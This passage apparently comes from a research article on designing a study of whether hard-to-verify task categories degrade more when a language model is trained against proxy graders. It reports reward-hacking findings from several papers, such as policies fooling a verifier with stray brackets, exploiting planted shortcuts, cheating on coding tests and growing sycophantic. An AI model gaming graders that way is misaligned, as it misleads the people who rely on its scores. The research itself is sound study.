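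The peak-to-final drops are too small to rank the categories reliably. The drop in science, 0.005, is smaller than the swing of 0.014 between two neighbouring checkpoints, and there was only one run per setting. The two highest scores in medicine were 0.3789 at step 250 and 0.3792 at step 350, so the position of the peak is uncertain by at least 100 steps, which makes the KL distance at the peak uncertain too.

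The fall on the external benchmark HealthBench is firmer evidence of a decline in medicine. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293, then fell to 0.277, losing 19% of its gain rather than the 25% given in the paper's text. With the strong verifier, the score peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and had lost only 3% of its gain by step 450. HealthBench has no science questions, so it provides no evidence about the ranking.

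*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a second study involving Scale AI, found the reverse ranking by peak-to-final drop. It again used GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The policy was scored every 20 steps on benchmarks that differed from the training prompts, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives the results for ordinary training, in percentage points. The drop is the best gold score minus the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, and the gap is the average difference between the proxy and gold scores over the same steps.

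| Policy size | Drop, medicine | Drop, science | Gap, medicine | Gap, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.0 | 17.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 4 billion | 4.7 | 21.6 | 46.9 | 46.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.5 | 15.9 | 50.0 | 48.1 |

Gold reward fell at least four times as far in science as in medicine at every size, yet the late gap was slightly wider in medicine every time. The drop is the better guide here because a gold judge that is always harsh on medical answers would widen the gap without any change in the policy. Yang and colleagues decline to interpret the gap's size for this reason. Some of the 3-point drop in medicine may come from luck in picking the best of 30 checkpoints, but such luck could hardly explain the 17-point drop in science. It is impossible to tell why the ranking by drop changed between the two studies, because they used different policies, gold judges and test prompts.

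### Putting categories on one scale

Gold rewards from different categories rarely have the same units. For programming, the gold reward may be the share of hidden tests passed, and for essays it may be a mark from 1 to 7. Even on a common percentage scale, some categories can fall further than others. In the 8-billion-parameter runs by Yang and colleagues, gold reward peaked at 31% in medicine and 67% in science, so medicine could lose at most 31 points from its peak. The experimenter therefore has to standardize the scores within each category before comparing declines.

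One option is to divide the drop by the gain that came before it. This ratio is easy to understand, but it becomes unstable when the gain is small. A category that gains 0.01 and loses it again has a relative drop of 100%, even though the whole movement may be noise.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) train one policy on the proxy and another on the gold reward, with identical settings. Their *normalized drop ratio* is the first policy's gain in gold reward divided by the second's. It is 1 if training on the proxy works as well as training on the gold reward, 0 if it produces no gain, and negative if it leaves the policy worse than it started. The ratio puts categories with different units on one scale. However, it requires a gold reward that is practical to train on, and it doesn't distinguish a category whose gold reward rose and then fell from one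 whose gold reward never rose much.

A third option is to divide the drop by the standard deviation of gold scores among the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. This standard deviation includes the judges' errors as well as real differences in quality, so unreliable judges inflate it. Suppose errors make up 19% of the variance in one category and 64% in another, and true quality falls by one standard deviation of true quality in both. The standardized drops will be 0.9 and 0.6 (the square roots of 0.81 and 0.36), so the category with less reliable judges will look more robust.

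Scoring the same answers twice, with independent judges, solves this. The covariance between the two sets of scores estimates the true variance, because independent errors cancel out. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a model for legal and other work, describes a similar check, in which the model's developers screen automatic judges by comparing the spread of scores between answers with the judge's own scoring noise. Of the three options, the corrected standard deviation is the most practical for a study of many categories, since it needs no extra training run and does not depend on the size of the gain.

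Categories can also differ in how much optimization they receive. If the grader gives every answer to a prompt the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. After 500 steps, the policy may have changed a lot in one category and hardly at all in another, and the second category would look robust only for that reason. Comparing gold rewards at equal KL distance corrects for this.

The experimenter measures the distance between the trained policy and the starting policy separately for each category. At each checkpoint, the trained policy answers the category's prompts, and the experimenter averages the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. With enough checkpoints, the experimenter can read off the gold reward in every category at distances of, say, 2, 5 and 10.

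KL distance can be measured per token (a word fragment) or added up over a whole answer, so the units matter. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of training on legal tasks, reports that accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 while the logged KL distance rose from 0.0009 to 0.007. Training software often logs the distance per token, and 0.007 per token would add up to 7 over a 1,000-token answer. Categories with long answers will reach a given total distance sooner than those with short ones.

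Comparing categories at equal steps shows a developer who will train on all of them for 500 steps which will be worse at the end. Comparing them at equal distance shows which lose more quality for the same amount of change in the policy. If the index predicts the drop only at equal steps, it may be predicting how far the policy moves rather than how badly the grader fails. But exploiting the grader also moves the policy, so holding the distance constant could hide part of the effect, and a study should report both comparisons.

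### A template for validating a predictor

The closest model for the whole exercise is a study of reward models in mathematics. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, wanted to know which cheap benchmarks predict how badly things go when a policy optimizes against a given reward model. They took 14 publicly available reward models and used best-of-n sampling, with up to 1,024 answers per problem, on 500 competition problems. For each reward model, they fitted the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues to the proxy and gold rewards, then calculated a *degree of overoptimization*:

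γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx

Here x is the square root of the KL distance, f is the gold curve, g is the proxy curve, and both integrals run from zero to the largest distance in the experiment. So γ is the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve.

They then scored the same reward models with 16 benchmark designs. Each design tests whether a reward model ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones, but the designs differ in the source and number of solutions. For each design, they calculated r², the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark scores account for.

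A design from the popular benchmark RewardBench, which pairs one human-written correct solution with one incorrect solution from an early version of GPT-4, had an r² of 0.03 when true accuracy served as the gold reward. The human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could do well by favouring shorter ones. A design with three correct and three incorrect solutions drawn from many models had an r² of 0.94. With a second policy, the r² values for the two designs were 0.01 and 0.84.

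A study of verifiability could follow the same steps, replacing reward models with task categories and the benchmark score with the index. But categories are harder to compare than reward models. All 14 reward models judged answers to the same problems from the same policies, so γ meant the same thing for each. Categories differ in their prompts, graders, gold scales and difficulty.

γ also needs replacing as the measure of decline, because it can be large even when gold reward never falls. For example, when independent noise makes up half of the proxy's variance, the area between the curves equals the area under the gold curve, so γ is 1. That is large compared with the values Kim and colleagues report against true accuracy, where 27 of 28 are below 1. The drop in gold reward from its peak to its final value is a better outcome for testing a hypothesis about decline.

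They also found that the design that best tracks γ is not the one that best predicts the results of reinforcement learning. They trained policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared benchmark scores with the policies' final accuracy. One design with an r² near 0.9 for γ had an r² of only 0.74 for final accuracy, while another reached 0.83. An index tuned to predict one outcome may likewise predict another less well.

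Results for individual categories under best-of-n sampling can also fail to carry over to reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues measured how well a reward model's accuracy in each of five categories predicted how far the resulting policy fell short of one trained on the gold reward. Under best-of-n, accuracy in four of the five categories correlated most strongly with the shortfall in the same category, but under PPO this held for only one, possibly because training on one kind of prompt affects the others. A study of verifiability therefore has to measure its outcome in reinforcement learning runs.

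### Where the gold reward comes from

A larger reward model is the cheapest source of gold reward and can score every answer at every checkpoint. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxies were trained on the larger model's labels, so its scores were correct by definition. That design is unsuitable for testing verifiability because the gold model labels poems as consistently as sums. The proxy is therefore never exposed to human disagreement about poems, which removes one of the mechanisms under test.

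A larger reward model is still only a proxy for real quality. Kim and colleagues used the best-performing of their 14 reward models as one of their gold rewards, and its γ against true accuracy was 0.42 for one policy and 0.44 for the other. For the second policy, a different reward model came closer, with a γ of 0.35. These results are from mathematics, where reward models have the advantage of clear right answers to learn from.

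Language models on a panel tend to make the same mistakes, so panels are less safe than they seem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their majority verdict with that of 100 people. If the average correlation between judges' errors is φ, a panel of k judges is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and three would be equivalent to 1.7. Mixing model families hardly helped, and the panel was at most marginally better than its best member.

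The Scale AI panel has some human validation. On about 3,200 verdicts per domain, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with medical and science experts. But the strong training verifier scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so there was little reason to trust the panel over that verifier when they disagreed. The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The experts had also judged answers written by GPT-4 models, so the agreement scores are weak evidence of the panel's accuracy on answers from a policy trained to maximize a grader's score.

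Whether gold reward rises or falls also depends on what the judges are asked. In the medical run with the strong verifier, panel judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting policy's answer on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 1.02 points lower overall. The judgement without the rubric is the more independent measure, because the rubric also defined the proxy reward.

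Hidden tests and answer keys are the most reliable source of gold reward, provided they are thorough and the policy never trains on them. Their scores still need interpretation. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy fell in all 16 legal tasks, and the share of answers in the required format fell almost in parallel, because the policy had learned to avoid giving definite answers. An answer key rightly marks these answers as wrong, but the decline doesn't show a loss of legal knowledge. A more serious limitation is that many of the least verifiable categories have no answer key.

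For those categories, the best source is probably experts with ample time. At half an hour per answer, scoring 100 answers at each of ten checkpoints would take them 500 hours for a single category. A design that needs less expert time uses an automatic judge for every answer and experts for a random sample at the start, the peak and the end. At each of these points, the experimenter calculates the average difference in the sample (expert score minus judge score) and adds it to the judge's overall average. Sampling at all three points matters because a judge that is accurate before training may become less accurate as the answers change.

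### When gold errors depend on verifiability

The gold reward is likely to be least accurate in the categories where the hypothesis predicts the most degradation, which is the main difficulty in measuring its decline. In Kohli's experiment, the panel matched the human majority on 90.9% of the items where the panel was unanimous, but on only 63.1% of the rest. Some of this difference may not be the panel's error, because the human majority is a less certain standard on contested items. If low agreement both lowers the index and makes the gold reward less accurate, the errors in the measured declines will vary with the index.

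*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise. Applying this to the gold judge gives, apart from noise,

measured decline = true decline − increase in the gold judge's bias

A constant bias in the gold judge cancels out, as Yang and colleagues point out, but a bias that changes with the policy distorts the measured decline. Suppose that quality falls by 0.10 in a category that is hard to check, while the judge's bias rises by 0.07 because it increasingly gives high scores to confident wrong answers. The measured decline is then only 0.03. A category that is easy to check, where quality falls by 0.05 and the judge scores accurately, will appear to have degraded more. This would hide or even reverse the predicted correlation.

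The exploitation rate has a similar problem, because it counts only the criteria that all three judges reject. If each judge independently catches 95% of wrong acceptances, 86% of them will be caught by all three. If each catches 80%, that share falls to 51%. The rate would be too low in both cases, but much more so in categories that are difficult to judge.

Errors in the gold reward can also create the correlation. If the policy starts filling its answers with headings and lists, a gold judge who dislikes them may mark down an essay but still accept a correct sum. The essays will seem to have degraded even if their content is as good as before. Noise can have the same effect, since a category with less reliable judges will have larger false drops from its highest score.

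Kim and colleagues encountered an unreliable gold reward when they extended their work beyond mathematics. In programming, where tests determined the outcome, their benchmark predicted it better than existing benchmarks did. In safety, where a language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, the r² between benchmark scores and outcomes was not significant. They attribute this to the unstable judge, though the comparison included only nine reward models.

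The most useful safeguard is to measure the decline in each category with two gold rewards that are unlikely to share errors, such as expert judgement and a hidden answer key. Two language models would be a poor choice, even if they came from different companies. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. If the difference between the two measured declines varies with the index, at least one of the gold rewards has errors that depend on verifiability. If it doesn't, the experimenter can be more confident, although this comparison wouldn't reveal a bias common to both. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives an example of two measures agreeing. In its health and finance runs with unrefined rubrics, both the win rate and the benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly.

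Two gold rewards also allow a correction for random error. If the two sets of declines correlate at 0.5 across categories, and the index correlates with each at 0.4, the estimated correlation with the true decline is 0.4/√0.5, or 0.57. The correction is valid only if the errors are independent of each other and of the index, so the check on differences has to come first.

The *self-internalization gap* is a possible supplement that needs no judge. The Scale AI team had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks for without being shown it. Within each of the four runs, its correlation with the panel's reward was 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The gap can't detect anything the rubric leaves out,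 so it is a check on the judges rather than a measure of overall quality.

The index and the gold reward must use different judges, including language models, so a model that supplied agreement scores should not grade the trained policy. The experimenter should also collect more judgements in categories with low agreement, until the gold reward has about the same standard error in every category. False drops caused by noise will then be roughly equal across categories, so they will no longer vary with the index.

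Finally, the experimenter can calculate how much the bias in the gold reward would have to change to overturn the result. If the gold reward fell by 0.03 more in low-index categories than in the others, a bias that fell by 0.03 more in those categories would explain the whole difference. The expert samples show whether a shift of that size is plausible.

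## Which other differences between tasks could produce the same correlation?

Even if the categories with the lowest index have the largest declines in gold reward, the difficulty of checking may not be the cause, because poems and proofs differ in many other ways. A *confounder*, a property that affects both the index and degradation, can create a correlation between them or hide one.

### A run in which task and grader changed together

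The published result that looks most like the predicted pattern is in ByteDance's *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used different graders for different tasks and recorded when the test scores stopped improving.

| Grader | Typical tasks | End of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Program that verifies the answer, such as a code sandbox | coding | none during training |
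| Reward model that compares the answer with a known solution | mathematics, logic | about step 2,800 |
| Reward model that compares the answer with a generated reference | creative writing, role-play | about step 2,100, followed by a decline |

The generated reference was an answer from the model before reinforcement learning, chosen by another reward model as the best of several. The order is what the hypothesis predicts, but in the table the grader changes whenever the task does. We therefore can't tell from the table whether creative writing declined because it is hard to judge or because its grader had only a generated answer to compare with.

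Shen and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of mathematics. They write in one passage that mathematics, creative tasks and instruction following all improved and then deteriorated, but in another that scores in coding and mathematics "steadily improved throughout the training process". Both passages describe the same initial run, on about six million prompts, so a difference between runs can't explain the conflict. The figure of 2,800 steps fits the first passage better, although Shen and colleagues don't say that scores fell afterwards. The safest conclusion is that coding kept improving and the result for mathematics is unresolved.

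Difficulty also varied. About 90% of the newly collected prompts received a reward above 0.5, the score for an answer equal to its reference. When the team read the high-scoring answers, many were worse than the references, and exploitation was more frequent and severe at higher scores. They concluded that low-scoring prompts are harder to learn from and less open to exploitation. But the score is the proxy reward, which exploitation raises, so it is not an independent measure of difficulty. High scores may also be more common in some tasks than others, because a grader can easily rate an essay above a generated reference essay, while a correct solution to an equation is hard to improve on.

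The team partly addressed this by standardizing scores within each domain before selecting prompts. When they added only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts to their original data, performance kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, whereas performance with the original data alone had levelled off. Adding 20% or 50% gave worse results. This suggests that some property of individual prompts matters within domains, whether it is difficulty or how easily the grader is fooled.

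### Difficulty

Difficulty can lower the index because judges make more mistakes on hard problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. The judges rejected correct solutions more often on harder problems, partly because they compared them with their own wrong solutions.

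Difficulty can increase degradation even when the verifier is equally accurate on every task. Suppose that a verifier accepts all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 80% of the time, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the policy is right 5% of the time, 49% are wrong, and training reinforces wrong answers almost as often as correct ones.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether harder tasks lead to more exploitation. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted two shortcuts in three puzzle games, a file containing the solution and a bug in the source code. They then made the games harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most of the five models used the shortcuts more often as the games got harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that 10% to 14% of the answers that passed the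 visible tests on LeetCode problems were cheating, a lower rate than on the easier HumanEval problems. It suggests that cheating successfully is also harder on hard problems.

These results are not strictly comparable, because Roth and colleagues tested finished models with a ready-made shortcut, while the models in *Countdown-Code* had learned to cheat during training. A study of verifiability that leaves out difficulty will exaggerate the effect of a low index if difficulty increases degradation, and understate it if difficulty reduces degradation.

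The usual measure of difficulty is the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. Zhou and colleagues averaged it over all 15 models, with 64 attempts each, so that it would not depend on one model's strengths. A pass rate measures difficulty only if passes can be judged reliably. If a judge scores poems, a low rate could mean that good poems are hard to write or that the judge fails to recognize them. Controlling for this rate would remove part of the verifiability effect along with difficulty. Item response theory, which uses a record of successes and failures to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of models together, has the same limitation.

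There are several ways to estimate difficulty without a checker:

- **Variety of answers.** Zhou and colleagues also sampled eight answers to each question from one small model and calculated the entropy of the final answers, divided by its maximum. The score is 0 if all eight agree, 1/3 if they split evenly between two answers, and 1 if they all differ. It gave the same overall findings as the pass rate. But every poem is different, so every request for a poem would score 1, and a question that the model always gets wrong in the same way would score 0.
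- **Human ratings.** People can rate any task, but *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes that their ratings mainly reflect what is hard for people rather than for language models.
- **Pairwise comparison.** A language model can judge which of two prompts is harder. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), Raina and Gales (2024) tried this on 658 reading questions. The resulting ranking correlated with difficulty at 0.40, compared with 0.18 when a model rated each question separately.

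None of these is very accurate. Pairwise comparison is probably the best choice across a wide range of categories, because it can use the same procedure for proofs and poems. The experimenter can check its results against pass rates in categories with reliable answer keys.

Agreement may also be lowest at medium difficulty. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) repeated an automatic judge's verdicts on whether medical answers met particular criteria. The repeated verdicts agreed 94.6% of the time overall, but only 90.5% for criteria that between 10% and 90% of answers met. A linear adjustment for difficulty would miss this pattern.

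Ambiguity can look like difficulty but needs a separate measure. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, found far more cheating on ambiguous problems than on unambiguous ones. Ambiguous instructions also make judges disagree, so they could produce the predicted correlation even among easy tasks. Before seeing any answers, annotators can rate whether a prompt leaves the task unclear.

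### Length

Longer texts take longer to judge because there is more to read. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimates an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. At that rate, reading two 150-word answers takes about a minute and a quarter, and reading two 600-word answers takes about five minutes, without any checking. In the response-time data that Kaufmann and colleagues analysed, the median correlation between time and text length for a single annotator was 0.47. An index that uses total time to measure checking effort is therefore partly a measure of length.

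Length may also make the proxy reward less accurate. *LongRM* (2025) tested how well reward models choose between two answers when the prompt includes long source material. Most did well with fewer than 1,000 tokens, but by 4,000 tokens every model's accuracy fell below 50%, no better than guessing. A category with long documents could therefore take a lot of work to check and also have an easily exploited grader, even if each sentence is simple to check.

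Time per word is a better measure of checking. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, annotators spent 338 milliseconds per word when they disagreed and 315 when they agreed, so time per word still partly reflects how hard the judgment was. Another method is to predict each annotator's time from the text's length and use the difference between the actual and predicted times. Subtracting an expected reading time works less well because people skim, so the result can be negative.

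Whether to control for length depends on the hypothesis. A 50-page contract takes more work to check than a paragraph, so a developer who only wants a warning of degradation can use total checking time. A researcher who wants to know whether verifiability adds anything to length as a predictor of degradation needs to include length as a separate variable.

Answer length also affects agreement. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), legal experts usually preferred the answers designed to be better, but these were often longer. The team regenerated the worse answers to be longer than the better ones, and experts judged 300 of the new pairs. From this, the team estimated that about 66% of the original above-chance preference was associated with length. Judges may therefore agree because one answer is longer rather than because its quality is easy to judge. Pairs used to measure agreement should have a similar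 mix of length differences in every category.

### Starting quality and room to improve

A category whose gold reward starts near the maximum can't improve much, and one that starts near the minimum can't fall far unless it improves first. Starting reward could be related to the index because developers have already trained most starting policies heavily on mathematics and code, which may have high indices and little room left to improve.

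The policy's initial skill in a category can also affect how well the grader catches its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more of the errors made by stronger models, probably because those errors are less obvious. If the policy already writes convincing mathematics, its mistakes there may be harder to catch than those in a category where it is weak.

To measure the starting level, the experimenter scores the untrained policy's answers with the gold judges. To estimate the room to improve, they can sample, say, 64 answers per prompt and compare the best with the average. One gold judge should choose the best answer and another should score it, because if one judge did both, its errors in favor of the chosen answer would exaggerate the room to improve. Like the agreement scores, both measurements should be independent of the outcome, so their prompts should differ from those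 used to calculate the decline.

### Spread of proxy rewards

Policies learn from differences between the rewards for answers to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how the size of these differences affects learning. The *reward variance* for a prompt is the variance of the proxy reward over the answers the policy is likely to write. Reward variance is separate from accuracy, which depends only on whether the reward model ranks answers correctly. For example, a reward model that gives three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them the same way as one that gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but its variance is 1,600 times smaller.

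They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Dividing the variance by eight doubles this lower bound. The bound applies to both gold and proxy reward. They also proved, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise gold reward, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly.

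To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the gold reward. They compared five ordinary proxies with a sixth that ranked answers exactly as the gold reward did but compressed the scores. The sixth had a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations fit the theory, but they are imprecise because they come from only six reward models.

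Low reward variance could hide degradation in categories that are hard to check. If annotators disagree about a category, the reward model may learn to give similar scores to all answers in it. The policy then changes little in that category, and gold reward may still be rising when training stops. Razin and colleagues found that with longer training, gold reward levels off sooner under the imperfect proxies and may fall. Their theorem concerns the average over all training prompts, so applying it to separate categories in one run is an extrapolation.

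The experimenter can measure reward variance by sampling answers from the starting policy and scoring them with the proxy. The scores need a common scale, since doubling all rewards quadruples their variance. For a grader that gives only 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers it accepts, so it is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 5%. Reward variance and pass rate are almost the same information here, and no analysis can separate their effects.

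### Coverage in the reward model's training data

Comparisons for training a reward model are easier to collect when answers are easy to judge, so categories with a high index may also have the most comparisons. A low-index category could then degrade because the reward model had seen few examples of it. In that case, a developer could fix the degradation by collecting more comparisons, without making the task easier to check.

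*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model's weaknesses can differ sharply between categories. The researchers gave eight reward models pairs of answers in which one had a deliberate flaw, and kept the two answers almost equal in length in the legal and policy categories. One model with 3 billion parameters preferred the sound answer in every pair for one type of broken legal reasoning, but in only 21% of pairs where the flawed answer lacked appropriate caveats. Uneven coverage might explain such gaps, but the study did not measure it.

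The simplest measure of a reward model's training coverage is the number of comparisons in each category, but it should also take into account where the answers came from. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained only on other models' answers ranked such answers correctly 76% of the time, but the policy's own answers only 59% of the time. A reward model trained only on the policy's answers scored 63% on other models' answers and 66% on the policy's own. A category with many comparisons can therefore still have poor coverage of what the policy writes. The training data for published reward models are often unavailable, but an experimenter who trains the reward model can avoid the problem by using equal numbers of comparisons per category, with answers from the starting policy.

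### Type of reward

In the ByteDance study, the type of reward changed along with the task, and other experiments show that the type of reward can matter even when the task stays the same. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the small verifier whose rewards diverged from the reference rewards on mathematics wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. The policy learned to get wrong answers accepted by writing a single bracket or meaningless text. When the team trained on the same problems with a verifier that gave its verdict directly, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference reward.

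The effect of the grader can also depend on the task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared rule-based graders with language-model graders. The choice made little difference to training on problems with simple numerical answers, but a large difference when the answers were complex mathematical objects. Subtracting an average effect of grader type from every category would therefore be wrong for both kinds of problem. A better design uses the same type of grader throughout, or at least two types on the same categories.

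### Controlling for difficulty: an example

A *partial correlation* estimates how strongly two quantities are related after removing the part that a third can predict from each. With r for correlation, and the letters A for agreement, D for degradation and F for difficulty,

r(AD given F) = [r(AD) − r(AF)·r(FD)] / √[(1 − r(AF)²)(1 − r(FD)²)]

Suppose that agreement and degradation correlate at −0.5, agreement and difficulty at −0.6, and difficulty and degradation at 0.7. Difficulty alone would produce a correlation of −0.6 × 0.7 = −0.42 between agreement and degradation. The partial correlation between them, controlling for difficulty, is (−0.5 + 0.42) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.7²)), or about −0.14. Agreement therefore adds little to difficulty as a predictor of degradation, even though its raw correlation with degradation is moderately strong.

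This adjustment can be too small if difficulty is measured poorly. If 20% of the variance in the difficulty scores is random error, their correlations with agreement and degradation shrink to about −0.54 and 0.63. That error alone changes the partial correlation from −0.14 to −0.25. Since difficulty is hardest to measure in the categories without answer keys, a study should report how much the partial correlation changes under plausible amounts of error.

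Random error in the agreement scores can instead make a useful index look redundant. A comparison between the index and difficulty is fair only if the study measures both about equally well.

### What to leave uncontrolled

Adding every available variable to the analysis is a mistake, because some of them, such as the length of answers after training, are consequences of verifiability. When judges can't easily tell whether an answer is right, the policy may earn more reward by writing longer answers, and the extra text may make the answers worse. Suppose that low-index categories lose 0.10 more gold reward than the others, of which 0.07 comes from longer answers. Comparing only categories with equal final length would leave a difference of 0.03, but the *total effect* of verifiability is still 0.10, which is the extra loss a developer would see.

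Controlling for a consequence of verifiability, such as answer length, can even create a false relationship. Answers may lengthen because a category is hard to check or because its reward model is unusually biased toward long answers. Among categories whose answers lengthened equally, the easily checked ones will therefore tend to have the more biased reward models. If that bias makes them degrade more, high verifiability will look harmful.

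To estimate the total effect, the experimenter should therefore control for the length of prompts and of the starting policy's answers, but not for the length of answers after training. They should also not control for other things that change during training, including the variety of answers and the proxy's accuracy on the latest ones. KL distance is also a result of training, so comparing categories at equal KL distance measures something narrower than the total effect.

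Some variables measured before training may be effects of verifiability rather than confounders. Disagreement among annotators can narrow the spread of proxy rewards, and developers may choose a type of grader because a task is hard to check. Controlling for spread or grader type would then remove part of verifiability's total effect. The starting pass rate could also be low partly because earlier training had no reliable reward for that category. Before seeing the results, the experimenter should draw a diagram of the assumed causes, then report the correlation with and without any variable whose place in the diagram is uncertain.

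### Matching, stratification and regression

In *matching*, the experimenter compares categories that differ in the index but are alike in the confounders. This can start with the choice of prompts, for example by including only prompts of 50 to 150 words and medium difficulty in each category. Matching is easy to understand and doesn't assume any particular relationship between difficulty and degradation. However, it discards a lot of data, and the selected prompts may be unusual for their category, as mathematics problems would be if they were as easy as writing a birthday greeting.

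*Stratification* divides the data into bands, such as four levels of difficulty, compares high-index and low-index prompts within each band, and averages the differences. It keeps more of the data, but prompts within a band can still differ. It also becomes impractical with many confounders, since six with three levels each make 729 combinations.

*Regression* estimates the relationship between the index and degradation while adjusting for all the confounders at once. It uses all the data and can handle continuous measures such as length. But its estimates depend on the assumed shape of each relationship, and it extrapolates where comparable categories are missing. A reasonable approach is to match prompts on difficulty and length when building the categories, use one type of grader, and adjust for the remaining differences with regression.

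None of these methods works if the categories overlap too little. In the ByteDance study, all the creative tasks had a generated reference and all the coding tasks had a verifier. Matching would produce no pairs, every stratum would contain only one kind of task, and regression could not separate the effect of the task from that of the grader. Even with some overlap, the estimates can be imprecise. If the confounders together explain 90% of the variation in the index, the standard error of its estimated effect is about 3.2 (√10) times as large as if they explained none.

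Before training, the experimenter can plot the index against each confounder to see how much they overlap, then add categories that break the pattern. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models' accuracy in solving tasks correlated strongly with their accuracy in checking them. But Sudoku and certain logic puzzles were much easier to check than to solve, so they could serve as difficult tasks with a high index. Gift advice could supply easy tasks on which judges disagree. The experimenter can also hold the type of reward constant by grading both poetry and mathematics with a reward model trained on preferences, since no program can verify whether a poem is good. To hold difficulty constant, the experimenter can keep the same prompts and vary only the grader, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) does with test suites for coding problems. Even then, training on one category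 can change the policy's behaviour in another. Adjusting for the categories' own properties does not remove this effect, which is called spillover.

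## Can categories trained together be treated as separate observations?

Categories trained together usually can't be treated as separate observations. Twenty categories count as 20 observations only if each one's outcome depends on its own properties and its own random variation. The first condition is called "no interference", and *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) describes it as a common assumption in research on cause and effect. Spillover breaks this condition when categories share a policy, because every update changes weights that all of them use. The second condition can also fail, because an unlucky run can make many categories worse at once.

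### How far training on one category changes another

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. A researcher who looked only at the mathematics scores would record a decline of almost 9 points in one of the most verifiable categories, even though mathematics had not become harder to check. A short period of further training on mathematics brought the score back to 66.0.

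The order of training also affects scores. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained only on science questions scored 38.3% on a science test. Further training on mathematics lowered the score to 25.4%, but a policy trained on mathematics before science scored 40.8%.

Mixing the categories in every batch seems to do less harm. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that training on an even mixture of six reasoning domains matched or beat training on each domain separately. But *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) tried several ratios of mathematics to chat, and the mixed policies always did worse than the best specialists.

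Small averages can also hide larger effects. In *CARE-RL* (2026), training only on chat raised instruction following by 2.0 points and lowered mathematics by 1.9, so the average change across the two domains was only 0.1 points. Spillover of 2 points would matter here, since the drops in medicine in *Rubric Dropout* were only 3 to 5 points.

Exploits can also spread. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to game coding tests. Its rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. The amount of spread may depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on examples of 13 kinds of coding exploit and testing them on 13 others. Without a prompt to look for exploits,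 GPT-OSS 20B used the new ones in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%. This was supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning might give different figures.

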